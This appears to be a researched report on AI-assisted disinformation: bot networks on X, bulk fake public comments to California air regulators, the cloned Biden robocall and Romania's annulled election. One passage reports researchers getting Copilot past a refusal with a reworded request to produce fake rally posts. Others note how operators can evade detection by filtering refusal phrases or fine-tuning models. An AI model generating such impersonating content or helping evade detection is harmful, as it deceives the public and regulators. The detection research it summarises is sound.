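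The network supported Trump and attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and four Democratic candidates for the Senate. It also opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and defended a voter ID law in North Carolina. It supported one candidate in each of two Republican primaries, with more than 1,200 posts about an Ohio Senate race and 2,800 about an Arizona House race. Both candidates lost. Many other replies were about sports, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary users.

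By mid-September the network had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one like or repost for every 23 posts. The accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But replies appear under other people's posts, so people can see them without following the account, and a typical reply got several dozen views. At 40 views each, 130,000 replies would have had about five million views. The number of people reached would be much smaller, because the same readers probably saw many of the replies. The total also includes views of replies about hockey.

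Linvill and Warren could not identify the sponsor. Given the network's size and the care put into the profiles, they thought it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast ran it. They also thought the choice of targets did not suggest a foreign government, and called a domestic campaign "possible, if not likely". They based these judgments on plausibility and had no payment or login records to support them. The network's praise for certain candidates does not show that any of them paid for it.

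### Evidence that depends on carelessness

Yang and Menczer (2023), at Indiana University, had used the same kind of mistake a year earlier in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request, and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was poor evidence of a bot, because 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

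Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer picked out all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three and called them the "fox8" botnet. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, posted stolen selfies and followed one another. In 81% of the tweets that revealed ChatGPT's involvement, it was refusing to write something harmful. Harmless requests seldom produce a refusal, so most of the operator's requests may still have been harmless.

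Yang and Menczer drew the 1,140 accounts from the 9,112 that had posted the telltale phrase, so their count leaves out any account in the same botnet that never posted it. An operator can avoid posting the phrase by filtering out posts that contain it or by using a model that doesn't refuse. Yang and Menczer therefore thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". They may be right, but their method can't show how many operators avoid the phrase.

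Methods that did not rely on such slips did badly. Botometer, a tool that gives accounts a bot score, rated nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did fairly well on a test set in which half of the accounts were bots. With the same cut-off, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets. The detector scored even "thank you" and "amen" above the cut-off.

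Operators were still making revealing mistakes in late 2024. The researcher Elise Thomas found another group of pro-Trump accounts shortly before the election and confirmed her suspicions by searching their posts for "refusals and confessions", according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024).

The pro-Trump accounts that Alethea found, at least 400 of them, seem to be the ones that used language models to reword the same messages. According to Alethea, the software took its material from various partisan sources. When those sources disagreed about the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the accounts began to contradict one another, which made the network easier to map. Real Trump supporters can disagree about Epstein too, so the contradictions are useful only alongside other evidence that the accounts were connected. Alethea's summary, which also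 advertises the software Alethea used, gives no figures for how many people saw the posts.

### The rally in Kirkland Lake

On 31 July 2024 Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, held a rally in Kirkland Lake, a small mining town in northern Ontario. Three days later, hundreds of accounts on X claimed to have just come home from it, "buzzing" with energy. Each account had fewer than five followers, and very few gave a location in Canada, according to CTV News' *Conservatives deny claim they are behind bot posts after Poilievre rally*. The Liberals, then in government, and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) blamed the Conservatives, as meadowlakeNOW's *Study finds no evidence Tories were behind bot campaign* (2024) reports. The Conservatives denied any connection.

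The main evidence for the accusation was that the posts praised Poilievre. But clumsy fake praise can embarrass a politician, so an opponent could also have had a motive.

The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024) reports an investigation by several Canadian university teams. An early assessment, Social Media Lab's *Welcome To The Battle Of The Bots*, had described about 200 bots copying and pasting the same text. The later analysis found 140 different texts in the 141 posts still available. Some broke off mid-word at X's 280-character limit, and five described meeting a single mother in Kirkland Lake. The investigators concluded that a cheap or badly prompted language model had written the posts.

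The investigators counted at least 437 accounts. An X user had captured 300 of them in screenshots, and the investigators found 137 more in the 141 surviving posts. Only six of the 300 were still active two weeks later. If X had removed the same share, 98%, of all the bots, the number that survived would put the total at about 7,000, which the investigators gave as an upper limit. The true number was probably well below that, because the public screenshots may have led X to remove those 300 accounts faster than the others.

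Nearly all the accounts were only days old when they praised the rally, and their other posts provide the best evidence about the sponsor. The accounts usually claimed an identity, mentioned a recent news story and gave an opinion on it. Only 12 of the 146 accounts that the investigators could still examine had posted anything else about Canada, so a Canadian party would have had little reason to pay for them. The investigators found no evidence that a party or a foreign entity had used the network for political purposes, and thought that somebody was probably testing a system for mass-producing posts.

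This makes the accusation against the Conservatives unlikely, but doesn't disprove it. A party could hire a firm that uses the same bots for other clients. The idea that this was a test is an inference, because nobody has identified the operator. X probably had login records that could have helped. Several members of Parliament had asked X for information, but it had given the public none by the time the investigators published their report.

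Such posts were easy to make. Researchers in Montreal and Ottawa asked five free chatbots for 50 short first-person messages about attending a political leader's event, repeating the request for each of five Canadian party leaders. Four produced the messages for every leader, although Microsoft's Copilot needed a reworded request in one case. Google's Gemini refused. The researchers concluded that somebody with modest skills and resources could run an effective operation. This weakens Linvill and Warren's argument that one enthusiast was unlikely to have run the American network.

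### Whom Canadians blamed

Very few Canadians saw the original posts, but posts about the bots received millions of views on X, and the press spread the story further. The investigators estimated that several million Canadians heard about the bots. They could not count views of posts that X had removed, but even if the bots had reached ten times as many people as the surviving posts suggest, the later discussion would still have been far larger.

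The investigators also used an AI model to sort 4,011 posts about the affair by whom they blamed. About a third blamed somebody. Of those, more than 75% blamed Poilievre or the Conservatives, 16% a foreign power and 8% one of the other parties. None of the posts offered clear evidence.

Between 16 and 21 August, a survey of 1,437 Canadians found a similar pattern. Of the respondents, 59% thought bots had written the posts, and 45% thought a political party or an individual was possibly responsible. Of those who suspected a party, 79% named the Conservatives, 18% the Liberals and 11% the NDP (people could presumably name more than one).

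About two-thirds of Liberal and NDP supporters thought the posts helped the Conservatives, while Conservative supporters thought they helped the Liberals most. The survey shows that many people suspected Poilievre's party of a deception for which there was no evidence, but it cannot show whether anyone changed their vote or their opinion of him. The bots had reached too few people to cause this suspicion by themselves, so most of the damage to the party's reputation must have come from the accusation.

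### How researchers find coordinated accounts

Software can look for coordination even when no account makes an obvious mistake. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method. Researchers choose a trace that independent users would be unlikely to share, such as the same wording, links, images, usernames or posting times. They then measure how similar each pair of accounts is, discard the weak connections and look for clusters in the rest.

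Suppose accounts A and B each post ten images, and eight are the same. Together they have posted 12 different images, so one common measure gives a similarity of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Account C also posts ten images but shares only one with A, so their similarity is 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05. If the threshold is 0.5, only A and B stay linked. If B is also linked to D, and D to E, then A, B, D and E form a cluster that somebody should examine.

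Shared material is stronger evidence of coordination when it is rare. Thousands of strangers may post the same photograph of Taylor Swift, so Pacheco and colleagues suggest giving popular items less weight. Shared usernames can be more revealing. In one cluster they found, six accounts passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to raise money from both sides.

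Lowering the threshold for calling an account a bot catches more of a network but also flags more real fans and activists. USC Viterbi's *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) describes a study that used a deliberately cautious method and identified 34 accounts. The researchers thought they had probably found only a small part of the activity.

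The clusters can contain real people as well as bots, and Pacheco and colleagues found both working together in the same campaigns.

*Manufactured debate*, an investigation by the European Broadcasting Union's Eurovision News Spotlight, also found both. It covers at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine public media outlets from April 2025 to March 2026. The largest coordinated group supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Its members posted nearly identical messages, and the same misspelled hashtag appeared under posts by several broadcasters. Yet most of the broadcasters that found this group thought most of its accounts belonged to real Iranians abroad, who had probably copied the text from messaging apps. One German outlet also found what looked like a smaller automated layer.

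A group of accounts on the other side looked much more like bots. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence calling for harsh punishment of Iranian demonstrators, over 190 of them within one minute. Many of the profiles were new, and some details pointed to India and to the sale of comments. The investigation did not establish who was behind any of the campaigns, though the Iranian government is an obvious suspect. It also gave no evidence that AI wrote the comments, and posting the same sentence 200 times does not require a language model.

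According to the article, Iran generated more "coordinated inauthentic activity" than any other topic. That may be true, but the largest group should not count as inauthentic if most of its members were real people expressing their own views.

### Why a comparison group matters

Real people who care about the same subject share links and reply to one another, so researchers need to know how much of this is normal. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) looked at how often covert accounts run by different governments interacted, and reported that they were working together. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) checked this claim by comparing the accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time.

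*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains how researchers can build such a comparison group. They take the hashtags the covert accounts used, search for other people who used them while the operation was active, and collect up to 100 tweets from each person. For China, Pantè and colleagues had 890 state-backed accounts and 76,286 ordinary ones.

Pantè and colleagues scored how unusual each account's contact with another country's accounts was. The score is the share of the account's own activity that went to the other country, multiplied by the share of the other country's output that the account engaged with. Suppose an account made 20 retweets, and five were of posts by the other country's accounts, which had written 100 posts in total. Its score would be 5/20 × 5/100, or 0.0125. They then tested whether the state-backed accounts tended to score higher than the ordinary users, and ran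 similar tests on shared links, hashtags, retweets and wording.

None of the 197 tests found a statistically significant difference. The p-value for retweets between accounts from Qatar and those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates was 0.49, although these accounts had looked suspiciously close in the raw totals. If state-backed accounts were no more inclined to retweet one another than ordinary users were, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

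This is good evidence against the earlier claim, but a test can miss coordination that is rare or well hidden. The paper reports only that it found no statistical evidence of states coordinating with each other. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, went further in Lee (2025), *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations*, and said that no state was coordinating with another. The comparison group also covered only some of the known operations, and choosing people by hashtag may have made it too broad or too narrow. The tests concerned only contact between countries, so the result doesn't mean that state-backed accounts behave like ordinary ones in general. Twitter had already linked these accounts to governments.

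A comparison group can also support a suspicion. Yang and Menczer found that 0.2% of possible pairs of fox8 accounts had replied to each other. The rate was about 12 times lower, 0.016%, among the other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase about AI. They chose this group over random Twitter users, who reply to one another so rarely that nearly any community would look coordinated in comparison.

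### AI-written posts in the 2024 election data

Readers struggle to recognise AI-written posts. In an experiment, 1,122 participants correctly picked out AI-written messages about the 2024 American presidential debate in 58.6% of comparisons, according to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). They tended to think that people had written the negative messages.

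Some detection software does much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, made almost no mistakes on their texts and was nearly as accurate on passages of under 50 words. The commercial detectors did better than RoBERTa, an open-source model, but a RoBERTa detector can also do well when researchers train it on the right material. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 99% on social media posts from standard language models. Accuracy fell significantly when the models had been further trained on human-written text, which a bot operator could also do.

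Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined a text detector with a search for coordination. He mixed GPT-written messages into real posts and tested several detectors. RoBERTa performed best. He then grouped the flagged messages by user, time and topic, which revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. In real data from the 2024 presidential election, the method found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

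Grouping flagged posts should remove many of a detector's errors. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts will produce 10,000 false alarms per million, but most will be scattered among unrelated users and topics. The remaining errors may still look like a campaign. For example, a detector that mistakes formal slogans for AI text will flag many volunteers who post the same party's slogans on the same evening.

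A steady error rate would not by itself create the increase Grimme found. But supporters probably post more slogans as an election approaches, so the number of errors could rise too. Researchers could test this by running the detector on posts from before the 2016 election, when AI-written posts would have been very rare. If it found a similar increase, at least part of the 2024 result would probably be an error.

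## Twenty thousand comments to a California air regulator

Emails to a regulator go straight to the officials who make the decision, without having to find readers first as bots on X do. On 6 June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails had urged the board to reject the rules. They were sent through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises AI tools for political campaigns. At least three of the people named as senders later said they knew nothing about the messages.

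According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules would have let manufacturers keep selling gas appliances but charged them between $50 and $500 for each one sold. They would also have set targets for electric models, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036. The district expected the resulting fall in smog to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

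### Who ran the campaign

The *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick in February 2026 through public records requests, and district staff confirmed the finding. The investigation also appeared as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign. In August 2025 he said in a sponsored article in the magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", as reported by Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

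CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 agreed to send a message. Klink said the company had guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early in two rounds of outreach. The guarantee gave CiviClick a reason to invent messages, but it is not evidence that the company did so.

South Coast AQMD's online list of comments fits the description of two rounds. It includes a file of 9,331 opposing comments received on 13 March 2025 and another of 14,369 received on 3 June, or 23,700 in all. The list doesn't name the firms that sent them. Groups that supported the rules have built a searchable database of the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, and say that most came in bulk from CiviClick and the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies. Some of the 23,700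 may therefore have come through a different company.

Supporters of the rules also sent comments in bulk, including 936 from the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. In the batches that the district received in 2025, opposing comments outnumber supporting ones by more than four to one. Excluding the two largest files, about 5,900 comments support the rules and 3,500 oppose them.

The records and Klink's own statements show that somebody organised the opposition, which is ordinary lobbying if the people named had agreed to take part. Nobody has established who paid. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the gas utility SoCalGas. But the firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs his own business, so the connection is weak evidence that Sempra paid for the emails.

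### Five replies from 172 people

The volume made district staff suspicious. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, they looked for patterns in the messages' language and metadata, then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they had no knowledge of it. The district said this did not allow it to draw "a definitive conclusion regarding the authenticity of the entire batch".

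Three out of five is 60%, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all the named senders who were unaware of their messages is roughly 15% to 95%. If the true share were 15%, five senders chosen at random would include three or more unaware ones about one time in 40. The chance of three or fewer would be about the same if the true share were 95%.

Even that wide interval is valid only if the five who replied were typical, and they may not have been. Somebody angry about a forged letter may be more likely to reply than somebody who remembers sending a real one. But an invented person cannot reply, and a real person who never wrote to the district may take its message for a scam.

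Very different situations could have produced the same five replies:

- Suppose that 17 of the 172 people were unaware of their messages and three of them replied, while only two of the other 155 did. The true share would be 10%.
- Suppose instead that 150 were unaware and three of them replied, along with two of the other 22. The true share would be 87%.

Because 167 people did not reply, the number in the sample who would disown their message could be anywhere from three (if all 167 sent theirs) to 170 (if none did), or between 2% and 99%. The share among all 20,000 is even less certain because the district has not said that it chose the 172 at random. If staff picked the messages that looked most suspicious, the sample would exaggerate the problem.

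People may also disown a message they approved, since someone who tapped a button on a phone in March may not recognise the resulting letter months later. So the replies are good evidence that CiviClick's campaign used some people's names without their consent, but they give almost no information about how many. Mary Nichols, who used to chair California's statewide air regulator, writes in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that "a majority of respondents" had denied sending the comments. That is accurate, but she leaves out that the majority was three people.

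### How to find the true share

A better check would start with a random sample from the two large files. Investigators would show each person the exact message and its date, and ask whether they wrote it, approved it, could not remember or had never agreed to it. They would write first, then phone or visit anyone who did not answer.

Repeated attempts to reach people matter more than sample size, because the width of the possible range equals the share of people who never answer. The table assumes a sample of 400 in which 30% of those who answer disown their message.

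| Share who answer | Answers | Disowned | Possible share of all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 6 | 1.5% to 96.5% |
| 60% | 240 | 72 | 18% to 58% |
| 90% | 360 | 108 | 27% to 37% |

Sampling error would add at most about five percentage points in each direction. Contacting 10,000 people would reduce it to one point, but if only 5% of them answered, the range in the last column would still be as wide as it is in the first row.

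Investigators should ask people named in the supporters' bulk files the same questions. If 8% of them also disowned their messages, forgetfulness might explain a similar share of the denials on the other side.

CiviClick's records could settle the matter faster. When a person agrees on a website, the site normally records the time, their internet address and the page they saw. Thousands of messages created within minutes in alphabetical order would suggest that someone had loaded the names from a list. Prosecutors could demand these records, but journalists and advocacy groups cannot.

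### Whether AI wrote the messages

The *Times* investigation said it was "not clear how AI was deployed", although GovTech's headline called the comments "AI-generated". The suspicion that AI was used came mainly from CiviClick advertising itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Clevinger has since told the *Times* and Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The district has not concluded that AI wrote the comments.

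Clevinger has an interest in denying it, but nobody has published evidence that he is wrong. Staff found one email that thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. That mistake could have come from a language model, a hurried person or a badly designed template. Staff also found that several messages, supposedly from different people, came from one CiviClick email address, but this could also happen if a company sent emails on behalf of willing residents.

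The files on the district's website are unlikely to help. The one with 14,369 comments is 960 kilobytes, or about 67 bytes per comment, which is enough for a name and a city but hardly for an individual letter. Either the senders shared one text or the district posted only a list of senders. Running a detector of AI-written text would require the original emails.

Many retellings left out the uncertainty. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) is headlined "20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law", which presents both the use of AI and the effect on the vote as facts. Sending a letter in someone's name without permission wrongs that person whether a chatbot or an employee wrote it.

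### What else could explain the vote

Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board, because most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. That shows the volume was unusual, but not that it changed anyone's vote. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether it had.

Board members had other reasons to vote no. Floodlight reports that they cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electric grid. The Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025) reported that Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, had threatened to sue regulators if they penalised gas appliances. SoCalGas and its allies had also persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Charlie Spatz, a researcher at a watchdog group, told LAist before the vote that this was one of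 the gas industry's largest efforts to delay a rule.

*The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a press release from an Orange County supervisor's office, credited the more than 250 people who "spoke out against" the rules at the meeting. According to the *Times*, about 250 people took part in total, and some supported the rules.

Klink's claim that CiviClick made the "ultimate difference" is weak evidence because he was advertising his own success. When the *Times* questioned him, he called the campaign "an important part of a larger outreach effort" that included almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

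The close vote makes it easier to imagine that the emails had an effect, but they would probably have had to sway at least two members to change the outcome. If only one of the seven opponents had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 6, and a tie normally defeats a proposal. The members' correspondence from before and after the first bulk file arrived in March might show whether any of them changed their minds, and why. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider weaker ones.

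### The emails sent through Speak4

The evidence of impersonation is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a much smaller campaign targeted a different air district. A watchdog group obtained 85 emails to board members through a records request. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

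At least ten of the 85 emails, or about 12%, were unauthorised, whereas the South Coast check confirmed only three cases among more than 20,000 comments. The true share could be higher in both places.

The emails came through Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI, on behalf of the Common Sense Coalition. The coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. It says its campaign did not use AI. Nichols's article originally said it did. Her syndicator issued a correction, but the headline still includes the words "AI campaigns".

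In spring 2026, the Bay Area district's staff recommended delaying its rule on gas water heaters by a year. Lobbying disclosures cited in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) show that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. A photo caption in the article says that Chevron "helped back an AI campaign", but the *Chronicle* had reported on the 85 emails in March, before that quarter began. The payment shows that Chevron supported the council while the council was lobbying against the rule, but it does not show that Chevron paid for the forged emails.

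CiviClick has faced a similar complaint in North Carolina, where it sent emails supporting a gas pipeline. Takemura reports that two county commissioners replied to constituents who turned out not to have written to them. This makes it less likely that all three people who issued denials in California had simply forgotten, though it doesn't show whether the company, its client or a supplier of names was at fault.

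### Requests for an investigation

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). They extended the request to the Bay Area in March. Later, 22 state and local officials wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. (Astroturf is organised lobbying made to look like spontaneous public opinion.) The Sierra Club had campaigned for the rules, so it has an interest in discrediting the opposition, but it acknowledges in its releases that nobody knows who funded the emails or whether anyone broke the law.

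No formal investigation had begun by mid-March. As of early December 2026, neither Bonta nor any of the four district attorneys appears to have announced one, though prosecutors do not always disclose their inquiries. Later reporting has not established how many of the South Coast messages were unauthorised.

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In California, SB 1159, a bill introduced in February, would clarify that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting laws. If CiviClick and the Common Sense Coalition are telling the truth about their use of AI, neither measure would have stopped their emails. Screening could also reject a real complaint that a resident had edited with a chatbot.

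The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and a requirement that people verify their submissions. It could, for example, email every named person a link to confirm their comment. That would catch many unauthorised messages, whether or not AI wrote them, unless the campaign had supplied email addresses that it controlled.

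## Elections: a cloned voice in New Hampshire and an annulled vote in Romania

Investigators learned far more about the fake phone calls made before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 than anyone has about the emails to the South Coast air board. They found out who ordered the calls, who made the recording, which software he used and how many calls went out, but not whether the calls kept anyone from voting. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of a campaign on TikTok, but the public evidence does not establish who directed the campaign, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

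### The calls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded message in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November, although people can vote in both elections. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, which regulates American phone companies, puts the number of calls at 9,581. Caller ID displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair. Biden was not on the ballot, and Sullivan was helping to run the campaign to write in his name, according to Fortune (2024).

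The FCC and its partners traced the calls back one company at a time. An industry group found that Lingo Telecom had put a number of them on the phone network. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, and Life named an affiliated firm, Voice Broadcasting, whose client was the political consultant Steve Kramer. On 23 February a New Orleans magician said publicly that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. He had used software from ElevenLabs. Kramer admitted his part three days later, and his emails and an interview with investigators support the admission.

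Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, but his behaviour fits that explanation poorly. He texted the magician "shhhhhhh" when the story broke, asked him to delete their emails, and kept quiet for five weeks. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, to get Phillips on the ballot in two other states. Kramer said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

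The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using the cloned voice. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer's lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. They also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The acquittal casts no doubt on who sent the calls, because Kramer admitted in court that he did.

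A federal court reached a different result in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. In November 2025 it ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters. He had never responded to the lawsuit, so the court took the voters' factual allegations as true without a trial. He says he will pay neither the voters nor the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### Whether anyone stayed at home

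According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the three voters all realised that the call was fake, and all voted. They may not be typical, since someone who believed the message might never have learned that it was false.

Biden received more than 79,000 votes and Phillips about 24,000 (Abels, 2024, *Dean Phillips didn’t win the NH primary. He said so himself*). The gap of 55,000 is nearly six times the number of calls, so the calls could not have changed the winner. They could still have kept some people from voting, but nobody appears to have measured this.

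A researcher could try to measure the calls' effect on turnout by comparing the people Kramer called with others who had similar voting histories. Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a file of people who had apparently voted in the 2020 Democratic primary, and states keep records of who votes. He said he had targeted 5,000 people. If about half of such people normally vote, turnout in two groups of 5,000 could differ by about two percentage points through chance alone. A researcher would probably detect the effect if the calls had kept 300 people at home, but not if they had kept 50.

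Publicity about the call would complicate the comparison. The day before the vote, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) warned that the message appeared to be artificial, and national news outlets covered it. Many recipients would have learned the truth in time, and some may have become more determined to vote.

### What Romania's intelligence services described

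Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was polling below 1% in Romania at the start of November 2024. On 24 November he won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94%. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified several intelligence papers, and on 6 December, just before that weekend's run-off, the court annulled the round. It cited the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, and money from undeclared sources. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won.

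The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers used a channel on the messaging app Telegram to tell supporters which videos to post, which hashtags to add and how to alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) independently describes the same channel, which handed out ready-made clips. DFRLab's researchers saved much of the material before the owners deleted it on 6 December.

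It is less clear how many of the accounts were fake. The service found that the accounts shared no internet addresses and treated this as a deliberate technique, but 25,000 people posting from their own phones would mostly have separate addresses too. In one group of 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11, TikTok found 76 that existed only to promote Georgescu, and linked most of the others to real people who were posting voluntarily. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), TikTok did not consider the growth organic but believed the participants were basically "coordinated volunteers".

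Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece, mocked the service for listing 797 accounts that were older than TikTok. According to Lupășteanu's *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* (2024), the service had already said that people outside China could open accounts on the Chinese version from 2016 by disguising their location. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have done so eight years before the election. Somebody might have bought old accounts, and the 797 accounts made up only about 3% of the network.

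TikTok's later figures strengthen the case for deception. According to InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry website, the company reported removing six covert networks that targeted Romanians between September and December 2024. They promoted several candidates, Georgescu above all. The largest had more than 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only in December, after the first round. It may be the network that the intelligence service described, since the two were similar in size.

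The totals for fake accounts and followers are harder to use. InfoRadar gives 92,958 fake accounts and about 1 million fake followers. A TikTok official reportedly told the European Parliament that the company had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The two sets of figures presumably cover different periods and use different definitions. Most social networks remove fake accounts all the time, so neither set measures an attack on the election.

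### The money

Georgescu declared that his campaign had spent nothing. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the account "bogpr", had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who promoted Georgescu. Because TikTok carried the payments, its confirmation is good evidence that they were made. It does not show that Georgescu asked for the money or knew about it, although the Institute for the Study of War wrote that his campaign had paid influencers.

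The amount attributed to Georgescu's campaign also grew as the claim was repeated. The intelligence service wrote that Peșchir had given away more than €1 million on TikTok, but did not say that all of it went to Georgescu's promoters. Agerpres (2024), the national news agency, put the financing of Georgescu's campaign at €1 million.

A rival party seems to have paid for part of the influencer campaign. The service listed a hashtag meaning "balance and uprightness" among those that promoted Georgescu indirectly, in posts that appeared neutral. The influencers described an ideal president without naming one, and many comments under their videos then named Georgescu. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. If Snoop is right, the party accidentally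 helped to pay for material that the intelligence services had presented as part of Georgescu's rise. This would not explain Peșchir's payments or the Telegram channel.

### Russia, AI and the votes

There is little public evidence of Russian direction. The second note states in a single line that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but does not name the state. It also describes more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, with methods typical of a state-sponsored attacker, but states that the service had no clear data on the attacker or on any effect on the election. Another Romanian agency says it stopped all the attacks, according to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*.

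Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports* points out that only one of the five declassified reports gives Russia a significant role. That report, the Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), reviews Russia's record of interfering in other countries' elections. This record makes Russian involvement more plausible, but it is not evidence of what happened in this case. TikTok reported a network linked to the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted users in Romania and Moldova, but did not say how large it was. Năstase's *Parliament/CSAT 2024 activity report analysed in defence committees* (2025) reports that a year later the head of a parliamentary defence committee said "state and non-state actors" had favoured a candidate. He was summarising what officials had told the committee, and he named no country in that remark.

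Sceptics can overstate their case too. Brussels Signal wrote that the papers contained no suggestion of foreign funding, but the first note says a South African company offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Nobody has shown who, if anyone, was behind the company.

Although the court's reasons mention AI, neither of the domestic intelligence service's notes describes a deepfake, a chatbot or any text written by AI. The notes describe people copying prepared messages and exploiting TikTok's recommendation algorithm. That algorithm uses machine learning, but so does every popular video feed, and the operators did not need AI of their own. The X accounts with telltale chatbot phrases, described earlier, are much better evidence of AI use.

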